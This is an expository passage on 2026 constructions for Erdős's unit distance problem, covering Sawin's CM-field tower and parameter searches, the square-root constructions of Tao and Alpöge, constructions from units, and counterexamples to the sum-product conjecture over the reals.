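Sawin again uses CM fields K = L(i), with L taken from an infinite tower, but the tower starts from a quadratic field F = Q(√A), where A is the product of a set T of odd primes. A second set S contains the primes whose ideals we compare, and each p in S has its own power k(p). Once we have chosen T, S, the powers and the window size R, the gain is a quotient with numerator

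log(1 − 1/R) + Σ log(k(p)+1)/(4e(p)) + ½·log(2π/e) − ⅛·log(4A) − ½·log log √(4A)

and denominator

log(2R·∏ p^(k(p)/(2e(p))) + 1),

where the sum and the product run over the primes p in S. The ramification index e(p) of p in L is 2 for p = 2 and for the primes in T, and 1 for all others, while the plain e is 2.718…. If L has degree f, the point set has at most exp(2f·denominator) points. Each has on average at least exp(2f·numerator) neighbours at distance 1, up to a constant factor.

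For the published exponent, T consists of the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43. S consists of 22 primes, the ten from 2 to 29 and the twelve 47, 71, 79, 97, 101, 107, 109, 139, 151, 163, 167 and 179. The powers k(p) fall from 50 for p = 2 to 6 for the five largest primes in S, and R is 72.

| Part of the numerator | Value |
|---|---|
| The twelve primes from 47 to 179 | +6.101 |
| The ten primes from 2 to 29 | +3.571 |
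| ½·log(2π/e) | +0.419 |
| −⅛·log(4A) | −4.725 |
| −½·log log √(4A) | −1.470 |
| log(1 − 1/72) | −0.014 |
| Total | 3.882 |

The denominator is 275.055, and 3.8822/275.055 is 0.014114. The three terms that involve only A and constants come from the class group, and together they cancel about 60% of the primes' contribution.

### What each change saves

The lattice lemma of Alon and colleagues loses a factor of 18ρ/π per degree. In the new tower ρ is √(4A), or about 1.6·10^8, so the lemma would subtract ½·log(18ρ/π), about 10.3, from the numerator. Sawin bounds the ratio of pairs to points directly, which lowers the numerator by only |log(1 − 1/R)|, or 0.014.

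The next improvement comes from the class group. The quotient of any two ideals that we compare, multiplied by its conjugate, is (1), so its class lies in a part of the class group of K whose size is at most twice the relative class number h(K)/h(L). To make the values of β·β̄ equal, and not just the ideals they generate, we also have to sort by the units of L, which adds a factor of at most 2^f. A theorem of Stéphane Louboutin bounds the relative class number by roughly (√ρ·log ρ·e/(4π))^f, whereas the simplified proof allows for ρ^(2f) classes. The total class group term in the numerator falls from 18.9 to 5.8.

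The quadratic base field F keeps the discriminant low. An odd number of the primes in T are 3 mod 4, so A is also 3 mod 4 and 2 already ramifies in F. The tower is unramified over F, and adjoining i to L causes no ramification either. Since L(i) = L(√−A) and −A is 1 mod 4, adjoining √−A can't cause ramification at 2, and adjoining i can't cause it anywhere else. Louboutin's bound uses (|Disc K|/|Disc L|)^(1/f), which equals √(4A) for this tower. For a tower over the rationals with the same 13 primes, the earlier estimate would only show that this quantity is below 4A, the square of that value, which would lower the numerator by another 5.1.

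Each of these three savings is larger than the numerator of 3.88, so if we undid any one of them and kept the same primes and powers, the formula would give no gain. Larger powers could make the numerator positive again, but they would also increase the denominator.

Using an ideal as the lattice reduces the denominator. It avoids both the step from α to α/ᾱ and the ordinary integer that clears the denominators, so the primes contribute only a quarter as much to it. With the older method and the same parameters, the denominator would be about 1,085 and the gain about 0.0036.

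### Allowing inertia degree 2

In the simplified proof, the split prime already had to split completely in the field generated by square roots. If T has 13 primes and the split prime must also split in Q(i), the primes that qualify have density 1/2^14, so we expect the smallest to be in the hundreds of thousands.

Sawin allows the primes in S to have inertia degree 2 in L, which halves the number of prime ideals above them. Suppose p ramifies in F, so that there is one prime ideal above it. Setting the square of its Frobenius element to 1 bounds the inertia degree by 2. Squares act trivially on a field generated by square roots, so this relation never removes a generator. If p stays prime in F, half of the allowed inertia degree is already used up, and we set the Frobenius element over F itself to 1. That element is the square of a Frobenius element over the rationals, so it costs no generator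 either. Both cases add one relation, but a prime that splits in F adds two, one for each ideal above it. By the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, the tower is infinite if

|T| + |S| + (number of primes in S that split in F) + 1 ≤ (|T| − 1)²/4.

None of the 22 chosen primes splits in F, so the left side is 13 + 22 + 0 + 1 = 36, which equals 12²/4.

The prime ideals of L above each prime in S must also split in K = L(i). For a prime that is 1 mod 4, they do because the prime splits in Q(i). Any other prime qualifies if it stays prime in Q(√q) for some q in T. It then already has inertia degree 2 in L, and adjoining i cannot raise this, so the ideals above it split. For example, 3 stays prime in Q(√5), and 7 stays prime in Q(√3). These primes don't help in Erdős's grid because they don't split in Q(i), but here they produce numbers of absolute value 1.

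The benefit of allowing inertia degree 2 depends on the size of T. If we required complete splitting with the same 13 primes in T, the relations would leave room for 11 primes in S. Assuming these are as large as their density suggests, a rough calculation with the same formula gives a gain of about 0.011, not much less than the 0.014 with inertia degree 2. With 81 primes in T, there would be room for 759 completely split primes, but each would have around 29 digits, and the gain would drop to about 0.008, compared with 0.0317 with inertia degree 2.

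### Searching for better parameters

The formula also indicates how to choose the powers. Raising k(p) from k − 1 to k adds log(1 + 1/k)/(4e(p)) to the numerator and log p/(2e(p)) to the denominator. This increases the gain only if the quotient of the two exceeds ε, which means

k < 1/(p^(2ε) − 1).

For ε = 0.0141 and p = 2 this gives 50. The same reasoning gives R = 1 + 1/ε, or about 72.

Sawin tried only a few values and described the parameters as far from optimal. *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) kept the 13 primes in T and searched over everything else. A greedy search reached a gain of 0.01517, mainly by replacing eight of the ten ramified primes in S with larger primes that stay prime in F. These unramified primes have twice as many ideals above them as ramified primes do, and each still uses up only one relation. An evolutionary algorithm,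 which mutates and recombines sets of parameters and keeps the best, then raised the gain to 0.01526 after about 23,000 evaluations. Frisina independently got nearly the same value for these 13 primes.

Enlarging T helps much more, because the number of relations we can allow grows like the square of |T|. The blogger known as nor, in *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, used OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro to find parameters with 81 primes in T and 1,264 in S. The primes then contribute 220.4, and the class group terms and the window subtract 51.7, so the losses fall from 60% of the primes' contribution to 23%.

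| Source | Primes in T | Primes in S | Gain ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawin | 13 | 22 | 0.01411 |
| Emmerich | 13 | 22 | 0.01526 |
| Bryan | 50 | 549 | 0.03104 |
| Frisina | 50 | 549 | 0.03106 |
| nor | 81 | 1,264 | 0.03172 |
| nor | 74 | 1,082 | 0.03185 |

In the last row, T is the first 74 odd primes with 379 replaced by 631. This replacement makes more of the small primes stay prime in F, so fewer of them require two relations. On MathOverflow, spiderduckpig made further replacements of this kind, but they raised the gain only to 0.0319.

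Frisina excluded primes that split in F and varied the size of T. The gain peaked at 0.03134 with 56 primes, and none of the larger sets tested did better. A larger T allows more primes in S, but those primes are larger and help less, while each new prime in T increases the discriminant. A new unramified prime p with k(p) = 1 adds ¼·log 2 to the numerator and ½·log p to the denominator, a quotient of log 2/(2·log p). For 16,063, the largest prime in the set with 81 primes in T, this quotient is 0.0358, only slightly above the gain of 0.0317.

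### Changing the proof

Going beyond 0.032 required changing the argument itself. *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists several such changes from late May 2026, all posted on MathOverflow. The first, again by spiderduckpig, refines the count of relations in the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. The usual form of the theorem counts all relations equally, but a relation whose equation involves only long words contributes less, a fact Hajir and colleagues had already used. A version that also gives the generators different weights raised the gain to 0.0333.

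Eric Naslund combined this with three improvements. He used a better bound on the value L(1, χ) that determines the relative class number, and he more carefully counted the finer classes into which we sort the ideals. He also used the true overlap of two discs whose centres are 1 apart, whereas Sawin's term log(1 − 1/R) comes from a smaller disc inside that overlap. With T re-optimised, these gave 0.03447, and a correction to the optimisation raised this to 0.03467.

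Naslund next replaced the packing bound on the number of points. That bound allows the points to be as close together everywhere as the closest pair, but the volume per lattice point limits their average number. For Sawin's parameters, the packing bound exceeds this average by a factor of (2ρ/π)^f. If we could use the average instead, the denominator would fall from 275.1 to about 265.8 and the gain would rise by roughly 3%, to 0.0146. Naslund's gain rose by a similar proportion, from 0.03467 to 0.03583, with only 39 primes in T.

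Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (July 2026) also gives the value 0.03583. Emmerich reports that updates to the MathOverflow discussion had already passed 0.036 in June.

### How far the method can go

Sawin also proved a limit. Take any totally real field L, any CM extension K, any set of prime ideals of L that split in K, any powers and any R. The exponent that the lattice and pigeonhole lemmas then give is at most

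1 + 1/4.116 ≈ 1.243.

To prove this, we show that 4.116 times the numerator is always smaller than the denominator. The relative class number is at least 1, so we can ignore it. The best R is 5.116, and with it the terms that don't involve primes add up to −4.6472. An ordinary prime p has at most f prime ideals above it in L, each of norm at least p, so its contribution is at most half the largest value of

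4.116·log(k + 1) − k·log p

over all k ≥ 0. For p = 2 the largest value occurs at k = 5, for 3 at k = 3, for 5 at k = 2, and for 7, 11, 13 and 17 at k = 1. From 19 on, the best choice is k = 0, which means not using the prime. The seven contributions add up to 4.6462, so the total is −0.001, which is just negative.

Coming close to this bound would require fields of large degree in which 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 all split completely and the relative class number grows more slowly than any exponential in the degree. There is no reason to think such fields exist, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument suggests they don't, since small split primes tend to produce many different ideal classes. So the ceiling of 1.243 is probably much too high, and Sawin suggests lowering it by proving that fields with many small split primes have large relative class numbers.

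Lower bounds for class numbers are harder to prove than upper bounds because nobody has ruled out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1 that would make some class numbers unusually small. The generalised Riemann hypothesis implies that Siegel zeros don't exist. A ceiling that depends on the hypothesis would still be informative, because a construction could exceed it only if the hypothesis were false.

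Frisina concludes that closing the gap between 1.031 and 1.243 requires new mathematics rather than more searching. That seems right for Sawin's formula, where many independent searches all ended near 0.031 or 0.032. However, the proof of the 1.243 ceiling assumes Sawin's versions of the lattice and pigeonhole lemmas. Naslund improved both, so 1.243 is not a proven limit for the newer versions. The only upper bound that covers every construction is still 4/3.

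### Why 4/3 is hard to improve

László Székely's proof of the upper bound shows where the exponent comes from. Noga Alon, in the companion paper he wrote with colleagues, calls it the shortest and most elegant proof. Székely draws a circle of radius 1 around each of the n points of P. When two points are at unit distance, each lies on the other's circle, so the circles pass through points of P a total of 2ν(P) times. The points and the arcs between consecutive points on each circle form a drawing of a graph. Székely discards the circles with fewer than three points and keeps only one arc where two join the same pair of points, which leaves at least ν(P) − n arcs.

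Two circles meet at most twice, so the arcs cross fewer than n² times. By the crossing lemma, any drawing of a graph with n vertices and E ≥ 4n edges has at least E³/(64n²) crossings. Combining the two bounds gives E³ < 64n⁴, so ν(P) is at most about 4·n^(4/3). In 2020 Péter Ágoston and Dömötör Pálvölgyi improved the constant.

This argument uses very little about circles. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* explains why that is a problem by replacing the unit circle with the parabola y = x² and counting pairs of points whose difference (x, y) lies on it. Two shifted copies of the parabola meet at most once, so the same proof gives an upper bound of order n^(4/3), and for the parabola some sets of points reach this order. One example is the set of integer points in a rectangle of width about n^(1/3) and height about n^(2/3). The vectors (j, j²) with |j| up to n^(1/3) fit into the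 rectangle, so a typical point is joined to on the order of n^(1/3) others.

For example, a rectangle of 100 × 10,000 integer points has a million points. The number of pairs whose difference lies on the parabola is

2·Σ (100 − j)(10,000 − j²) = 82,335,000,

where j runs from 1 to 99. This is already 82% of n^(4/3), which is 10^8.

Any proof of a smaller exponent for unit distances must therefore use a property of the circle that the parabola lacks. Valtr's norm leads to the same conclusion, since it also gives on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances. One difference is that n^(1/3) suitable vectors on the parabola lie in a single lattice of rank 2, while a circle through a rank-2 grid of n points contains at most n^(o(1)) grid points. The 2026 sets get more vectors on the circle by using lattices of very high rank, which produce far more points when projected to the plane. To turn this difference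 into an upper bound, we would have to control arbitrary sets of unit vectors, including those that don't come from any lattice we know how to describe.

In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Senger (2026) instead assumes that some sets have on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances and works backwards through the crossing lemma in search of a contradiction. Senger did most of the work between 2015 and 2021, got stuck, and published the unfinished attempt a week after OpenAI's announcement because of the renewed interest in the problem.

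### Which numbers of points are covered

Sawin's theorem gives sets with n^(1.014114) unit distances, up to a constant factor, for arbitrarily large n but not for every n. The values of n it covers depend on the degrees of the available fields. A non-trivial normal subgroup of a group of 2-power order contains an element of order 2 that commutes with the whole group. The subfield of L fixed by such an element has half the degree of L, and we can choose the element so that this subfield keeps all the required properties. Sawin uses this to show that the degree f can be any sufficiently large power of 2.

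For some fixed X, the field of degree f gives a set of at most X^f points in which the average number of neighbours is at least a constant times X^(εf). Given a large N, let f be the largest power of 2 with X^f ≤ N. Then X^(2f) > N, so the average number of neighbours is at least of order N^(ε/2). By the upper bound with exponent 4/3, a set of n points has an average of at most order n^(1/3) neighbours per point, so this set has between about N^(3ε/2) and N points.

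A random subset of at least half of these points still has many unit distances. The full gain ε therefore holds for at least on the order of N^(3ε/2) values of n up to N. For ε = 0.014114, this lower bound is only about N^(0.021).

Placing copies far apart and adding isolated points extends the construction to every n, but with a smaller gain. The average number of neighbours is still of order N^(ε/2), so the gain for every large n is at least half of 0.014114, or about 0.0071.

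Tseng's result for every large n avoids almost all of this loss. The exact bound in *Erdős unit distance exponent* is n^(1.03158935)/(128·M), where M is the product of the first 89 odd primes. Tseng chooses the prime ideals above each prime individually instead of using all or none of them, so the size of the set can vary in small steps between one degree and the next. The gain of 0.03158935 is less than 1% below the 0.03185 that the best parameter search gives when the bound doesn't have to hold for every large n. One likely reason is that the gain changes little with size near its maximum. The two sets of parameters that nor lists have denominators of 5,320 and 4,498, but their gains differ by only 0.4%.

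### When the new sets overtake the grid

A fixed gain eventually beats the grid, whose gain of about log 2/log log n tends to 0. For a first estimate of when this happens, we can treat both gains as exact and set them equal. This gives log log n = (log 2)/ε, or

log n = 2^(1/ε).

For ε = 0.014114, log n is about 2.1·10^21, and for ε = 0.03583 it is about 2.5·10^8.

The weak point of this estimate is log 2/log log n, which leaves out lower-order terms. A small relative error in log log n makes a large difference to n, so it is better to count the primes directly. Suppose the grid uses every suitable prime up to x, so that log n is about x/2. There are about ½·li(x) such primes, where li(x) is the logarithmic integral, the standard estimate for the number of all primes up to x. Each doubles the number of neighbours, so the grid's gain is about

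(log 2)·li(x)/x.

Setting this equal to ε and solving for x gives the third column of the table.

| Gain ε | First estimate of log n | log n from counting primes | Digits of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014114 | 2.1·10^21 | 3.0·10^21 | 1.3·10^21 |
| 0.03172 | 3.1·10^9 | 4.4·10^9 | 1.9·10^9 |
| 0.03583 | 2.5·10^8 | 3.6·10^8 | 1.6·10^8 |

The better count makes log n about 40% larger. With Naslund's gain, the new sets overtake the grid when n has roughly 160 million digits. With the gain of 6.24·10^(−38) from the simplified proof, log n itself would have about 5·10^36 digits when they overtake it.

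The smallest field that meets Sawin's conditions is generated by the square roots of the 13 primes in T and has degree 2^13 = 8,192. For this field, the formula gives a set of at most about 10^1,957,000 points, with an average of at least about 10^27,600 neighbours each. This guaranteed average is far below that of a square grid with the same number of points, where each point has roughly 10^91,000 neighbours. The guaranteed average first exceeds the grid's when L has degree 2^63.

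These estimates compare the grid's actual count with a guaranteed minimum for the new sets. The constant factors in the theorems make no visible difference at this size, but the new sets may well have many more unit distances than the proofs guarantee, in which case they could overtake the grid at a much smaller n.

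## Constructions that need less number theory

The tower of fields is the most specialised part of the 2026 proof, but point sets from much simpler fields already disprove the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture, u(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n). Soon after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos had also solved the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarised their ideas, and further copies continued independently from the summary. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model.

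Two very different arguments are now connected with Mythos. One replaces the tower with fields generated by square roots, and the other keeps a tower but replaces the split primes with units.

### Square roots in place of a tower

Terence Tao works through the argument with square roots in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* and calls it the Mythos construction. It adjoins i and the square roots of g distinct primes q₁, …, q_g, each of size about G, to the rationals, which gives a field of degree D = 2^(g+1). The ring B consists of all combinations, with ordinary integer coefficients, of products of i and these square roots. B can be smaller than the field's full ring of integers, but it is easier to handle. The height of an element of B is the largest absolute value of its coefficients. The number m is the product of t larger primes of size about T, each leaving remainder 1 on division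 by 4.

In the grid we looked for elements w with w·w̄ = m. Here unique factorisation may fail, so Tao asks only for the congruence

w·w̄ ≡ 0 (mod m),

which means that w·w̄ = a·m for some a in B. If w is small, then so is a, and there are few possible values of a. Allowing for all of them has the same effect as the earlier pigeonhole argument with ideal classes.

To find solutions, we look for sublattices Λ of B whose elements all satisfy the congruence. The multiples of m form one such sublattice, but its index in B is m^D, so its shortest vectors have height about m. We want vectors of height about √m, so we need a sublattice of index only m^(D/2).

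The Chinese remainder theorem lets us treat each prime p that divides m separately. Modulo p, the ring B becomes a product of finite fields, with one coordinate for each consistent way of choosing square roots of −1 and of the q's. The product has D coordinates in the field of p elements if all the q's are squares modulo p, and D/2 coordinates in the field of p² elements otherwise. Larger fields never occur, because the field of p² elements already contains a square root of every number modulo p. Complex conjugation swaps the coordinates in pairs, because p ≡ 1 (mod 4) and so −1 has two different square roots modulo p.

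We pick one coordinate from each conjugate pair and require it to be zero. If w₁ and w₂ both satisfy these conditions, then w₁·w̄₂ is zero in every coordinate, so p divides it. The conditions define a sublattice of index p^(D/2), and there are at least 2^(D/4) ways to choose them. Combining the choices for all t primes gives at least 2^(tD/4) sublattices of index m^(D/2).

For example, let g = 1, q₁ = 3 and m = 65, so D = 4. The number 3 is not a square modulo 5, so there is one conjugate pair, which gives two sublattices, the multiples of 2 + i and the multiples of 2 − i. Modulo 13, we have 3 = 4² and −1 = 5², so there are two conjugate pairs, which give four sublattices. Combining one from each group gives 2 · 4 = 8 sublattices of index 65², whereas the general bound guarantees four.

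Next we need a short vector in each sublattice. Minkowski's theorem says that a lattice of covolume V in D dimensions contains a non-zero vector of length about V^(1/D), up to factors that don't matter here. The covolume of B is at most G^(O(gD)), meaning G to the power of some constant times gD. So each sublattice contains a non-zero w of height at most

√m · G^(O(g)).

Then a has height at most G^(O(g)), which leaves at most G^(O(gD)) possible values. Different sublattices may give the same w, but at most G^(O(gD)) of them can share any one w. Tao states this bound and leaves out the proof, another argument with the Chinese remainder theorem. By the pigeonhole principle, some a therefore belongs to at least

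2^(tD/4) / G^(O(gD))

different elements w, all with w·w̄ = a·m. They have the same length under every embedding, so they become unit vectors in the plane after rescaling. For the point set we take all elements of B of height up to about √m·G^(O(g)).

### How the discriminant costs the fixed power

The argument works if the number of sublattices outweighs the losses, which requires g·log G to be small compared with t. Then n is about T^(tD/2), each point has about 2^(tD/4) neighbours, and the exponent gain is about

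log 2/(2·log T).

Tao's post has a 4 in place of the 2, which gives a smaller exponent of the same form. The gain would stay fixed if T did, but a higher degree requires more square roots. Each new square root raises the discriminant, which forces t, and therefore T, to grow.

Counting ideal classes gives a measure of the same drawback. Let q₁, …, q_g be the g smallest primes congruent to 3 mod 4. The root discriminant ρ is then 2·√(q₁⋯q_g). The bound h(K) ≤ |Disc K| implies that the 2^(tD/4) ideals outnumber the ideal classes once t exceeds 4·log₂ρ.

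| Square roots g | Degree D | Root discriminant ρ | Primes t needed | Largest of these primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 635 | 38 | 401 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1.0·10^7 | 94 | 1,181 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 1.7·10^17 | 229 | about 3,300 |

The primes grow very slowly compared with the degree, which is why this construction still does much better than the grid. The largest g that the losses allow is a small multiple of t/log t. Since D = 2^(g+1), log log n is then of order t/log t and log log log n is about log t. The number of unit distances is therefore

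n^(1+c/log log log n)

for some constant c > 0 and arbitrarily large n.

With a tower of bounded root discriminant, the losses are at most C^D for a fixed C, so a fixed number of primes is enough at every degree. For example, in the tower with ρ = 510,510, 38 completely split primes always give more ideals than classes. T then stays fixed, and we again get n^(1+ε). But in the tower we must also control how the primes split, by setting Frobenius elements, or their squares, to 1. Fields generated by square roots don't need this step because their inertia degrees are never more than 2.

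### Alpöge's one-page disproof

A one-page proof by Levent Alpöge uses the same kind of field to refute the sharper conjecture. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* (2026), which documents a formal version of this proof, states that for every C > 0 and every N, some set of n ≥ N points has more than n^(1+C/log log n) unit distances.

Here g is only a large multiple of log t, far below the limit of t/log t. The degree D is then about t^A for some constant A that we can choose. Since log n is about ½·Dt·log t, log log n is about (A + 1)·log t, and the gain log 2/(2·log t) becomes

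½·(A + 1)·log 2/log log n.

With A = 1, this matches the constant log 2 of the square grid. We can exceed any given C by taking A large enough. For C = 10, A has to be about 28.

The proof uses a different sequence of point sets for each C, and in each sequence the exponent still tends to 1. It therefore refutes the bound u(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n) for every constant C, but not the weaker bound n^(1+o(1)). The documentation calls the sharper bound Erdős's 1946 conjecture, although Erdős proposed it only later. OpenAI's prompt and Erdős's $500 prize both concerned the sharper bound, so Alpöge's page would have fully answered the prompt and qualified for the prize.

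The formalization took one working day, 11 June 2026. Claude, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex wrote it, directed from a single Claude Code session. It uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The only analytic input is the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions, and the algebraic part needs bounds for class numbers and discriminants but no class field theory. A separate program has checked that the formalization proves exactly the stated theorem, in a statement that uses only Lean's standard mathematical library.

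Morrison's evaluation problem is to prove the stronger result, with a fixed power of n. That result now has a Lean proof too. *Erdos90*, by the GitHub user plby, contains both a model's original formal proof of OpenAI's theorem and essentially the version submitted to the evaluation.

Alpöge's proof and Tao's Mythos construction appear to be the same construction with different values of g. The formal proof uses 2^(t·2^(g−1)) ideals, which equals Tao's 2^(tD/4). Tao says the bound with log log log n comes from optimising the parameters. The documentation credits the proof to Alpöge and does not mention Mythos.

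### Units in place of split primes

Anthropic's own paper on the problem, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, contains neither this construction nor this bound. It proves that, for infinitely many n, there are sets with

n^(1 + c·log log log n/log log n)

unit distances. This also refutes the sharper conjecture, but it is a weaker bound than n^(1+c/log log log n), and the fields come from an infinite tower. The new idea is to use units, so the unit vectors need no denominators.

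Kronecker's theorem rules this out in a CM field, so the paper uses fields that are not CM. For a small example, let θ = 2^(1/4), which is about 1.189. Both 1 + iθ and 1 − iθ are units, and their quotient is

ζ = (1 + iθ)/(1 − iθ) = −(3 − 2√2) + 2(√2 − 1)θ·i,

or about −0.172 + 0.985i. It lies on the unit circle, and so do all its powers, which are all different. Their real and imaginary parts are always integer combinations of powers of θ. But θ is a root of x⁴ − 2, and if we replace it by another root, iθ, ζ becomes about −0.086. The other extension of this embedding sends ζ to the reciprocal, about −11.6. The tenth power of ζ therefore needs a window with room for 11.6^10.

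In general, let K be a number field of degree d with at least one real embedding and r₂ conjugate pairs of complex embeddings. The units ζ of K(i) with ζ·ζ̄ = 1, where the bar sends i to −i and fixes K, form a group of rank r₂. If ζ = u + iv, then 2u and 2v lie in the ring of integers of K, and a real embedding sends (u, v) to a point on the unit circle. The point set consists of all (x/2, y/2), where x and y are in this ring and have absolute value at most M under every embedding. Adding 2u to x and 2v to y moves a point by distance 1.

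We still need many units that are not too large. The logarithms of the units' absolute values form an r₂-dimensional lattice, whose covolume is at most exponential in d when the root discriminant is bounded. So at least T^(r₂)/e^(O(d)) units have all their absolute values between e^(−T) and e^T, and a window with M = 4e^T is large enough for them. Unlike the units that OpenAI's model had tried, these are available in class field towers, because r₂ only has to be a fixed fraction of d. The paper takes a totally real tower over Q(√A), where A is the product of the primes from 3 to 23, and adjoins a square root of √A. Because √A is positive under one embedding of Q(√A) and negative under the other, r₂ is d/4.

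The paper then sets M = d². This makes log n about 4d·log d, while the logarithm of the number of neighbours is only about (d/4)·log log d, so the exponent tends to 1. The window doesn't have to grow with d, though, because all the losses in the proof are at most C^d for a constant C independent of d. If we fix M so large that T^(1/4) exceeds C, both the number of neighbours and the number of points are exponential in d. The paper's lemmas then give n^(1+ε) for a fixed ε > 0, which is the full strength of OpenAI's theorem. With the paper's constants, ε is only about 4·10^(−72), smaller than the 6.24·10^(−38) of the simplified proof.

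The argument using square roots doesn't need the original proof's tower, but it also doesn't give the fixed power of n. Using units instead removes the need for split primes and can still give the fixed power, but only in a tower.

### Horizontal and vertical amplification

For the constructions with primes, the exponent depends on how the degree D grows relative to the number of primes t. Using more primes enlarges a configuration, and so does raising the degree. Cosmin Pohoata, one of the three mathematicians behind the robust version of the counterexample, named the first method horizontal amplification and the second vertical amplification, and *A digestion of unit distance constructions* adopts his terms.

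| Construction | Number of primes t | Degree D | Exponent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | grows | 2 | log 2/log log n |
| Alpöge | grows | about t^A | ½·(A + 1)·log 2/log log n |
| Tao's version with square roots | grows | 2^(ct/log t) | c/log log log n |
| OpenAI | fixed | grows | fixed |

Erdős's construction is purely horizontal and OpenAI's final argument is purely vertical, while the construction using fields generated by square roots combines both. Tao can easily imagine that a human or AI might have found the square-root version first, as a fairly natural modification of the grid, and only later realised that towers would improve it. That order seems plausible, because one can start from the grid and add one square root at a time.

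The construction with units uses no primes, so t is 0. With a fixed window M, the construction is purely vertical. Letting M grow with d has much the same effect as adding primes, because each dimension then contributes more to log n.

### Sums and products of real numbers

Mathematicians soon applied units to another conjecture of Erdős. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two elements and AA the set of all products. If A consists of the integers from 1 to n, there are 2n − 1 sums but n^(2−o(1)) products. If A consists of the first n powers of 2, there are 2n − 1 products but about n²/2 sums. The sum-product conjecture is that A + A and AA cannot both be small, so that the larger of |A + A| and |AA| is always at least |A|^(2−o(1)). Erdős published it in 1976, and it is usually named after him and Szemerédi. For real numbers, the best proven exponent is slightly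 above 4/3.

In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) construct arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers for which both |A + A| and |AA| are at most |A|^(2−c), where c > 0 is fixed. OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number fields of large degree.

They start from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley. Let G be a short geometric progression, P an interval of integers, and A = GP the set of products gp with g in G and p in P. G has few products and P has few sums, and A partly keeps both properties. But a geometric progression spreads out exponentially, so this saves only a logarithmic factor compared with |A|². In a totally real field of degree d, the units can replace the progression and are much denser.

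A unit has norm 1 or −1, so the logarithms of its absolute values under the d embeddings add up to 0. The vectors of these logarithms form a lattice of rank d − 1, in which multiplying units corresponds to adding vectors. The covolume of this lattice is the regulator of the field up to a factor of √d, and Bloom and colleagues show in a few lines that the regulator is at most the discriminant. So if the root discriminant is at most ρ, at least about (Y/ρ)^d units have all their logarithms between −Y and Y. G is the set of these units. P is a box in the ring of integers, made up of the elements whose values under all embeddings are close to some large X.

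Each element of A can be written as a product of an element of G and an element of P in only one way. If u₁p₁ = u₂p₂, the unit u = u₁/u₂ equals p₂/p₁, which is close to 1 under every embedding. A short lemma then shows that u is 1 or −1, and −1 is impossible because the elements of P are all positive. To prove the lemma, suppose that |u| lies strictly between 0.618 and 1.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio and the golden ratio itself, under every embedding. Then u² + u^(−2) − 2 is at least 0 and less than 1 under every embedding, and it is 0 only if u is 1 or −1. If it weren't 0, its norm would be an integer strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible. The golden ratio is itself a unit with absolute values 1.618 and 0.618, so the bounds in the lemma can't be widened. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested the lemma, and the other main ideas came from the four mathematicians.

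It follows that |A| = |G|·|P|. Products of two units from G lie in a box only twice as large, so there are at most C^d·|G| of them for some constant C. This gives

|AA| ≤ C^d·|G|·|P|² = C^d·|A|²/|G|.

Every element of A has absolute value at most 2Xe^Y under every embedding, so A + A lies in a box of integers of about that size, and |A + A| ≤ (C′e^Y)^d·|A| for another constant C′. We first choose Y large enough that |G| exceeds C^d by a factor exponential in d, and then X large enough that e^(Yd) is only a small power of |A|. Neither X nor Y depends on d, so the saving is a fixed power of |A| as d tends to infinity.

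This again requires a bounded root discriminant. Using the record totally real tower of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, with ρ below 857.57, Bloom and colleagues get roughly

|AA| ≤ (419,531/Y)^d·|A|².

The factor 419,531 is proportional to ρ², so if ρ grew with the degree, Y would have to grow too. With Y = 1,140,402, which is e times 419,531, and X about e^Y, each degree of the field reduces the number of products by a factor of e, whose logarithm is 1, and adds about 1.14 million to log|A|. Dividing 1 by 1.14 million gives c = 0.00000087. If we instead fix the field and let Y grow, log|A| must be at least of order Y, and we save only a power of log|A|.

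An earlier version of the proof used small split primes, as OpenAI had done, and the four mathematicians were surprised that they could do without them. Anthropic hosts another proof based on units, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) sum–product bound over R*. There P consists of elements that leave remainder 1 on division by a large integer, which also makes the products unique. This proof gives a larger saving, 10^(−5), even though its tower has a root discriminant of about 21,000. The improvement comes from two sharper bounds, which together allow Y to be about 8,100 instead of 1.14 million. The number of products of two units from G is at most 5^d·|G|, whereas the bound used by Bloom and colleagues has an extra factor of the discriminant. The bound on the regulator grows roughly like the square root of the discriminant instead of the discriminant itself.

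For sums and products of more than two elements, G alone is enough. Bloom and colleagues show that for every k ≥ 3, some large sets A have at most |A|^(C·log k/log log k) sums of k elements and at most that many products of k elements. Erdős had expected an exponent close to k for at least one of the two. Because there are so few sums, some value must be a sum of k units in very many ways. This gives exponentially many solutions of x₁ + … + x_k = 1 in multiplicative groups of growing rank, and shows that the dependence on rank in a known upper bound for the number of such solutions is best possible.

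The set A also gives counterexamples in other number systems. If a prime p splits completely in K, reducing the ring of integers modulo a prime ideal above p sends A to the integers modulo p and preserves sums and products. Bloom and colleagues therefore again need a tower with a completely split prime, but the prime can now be any size. In characteristic 2 they use algebraic curves with many points instead of number fields, and for one field they get the exponent 1.906, which is much further below 2 than their exponent for the real numbers. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) gives counterexamples for related problems, including those about products of shifted sets and the set AA + A.

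### The integers

Erdős was mainly interested in sets of ordinary integers, and the counterexamples don't settle that case. The integers have only the units 1 and −1, and these sets need fields whose degree grows like log|A|. The sets also can't be mapped into the integers as they can be into the integers modulo p, because no nonzero map from the ring of integers of a larger field to the integers preserves both addition and multiplication.

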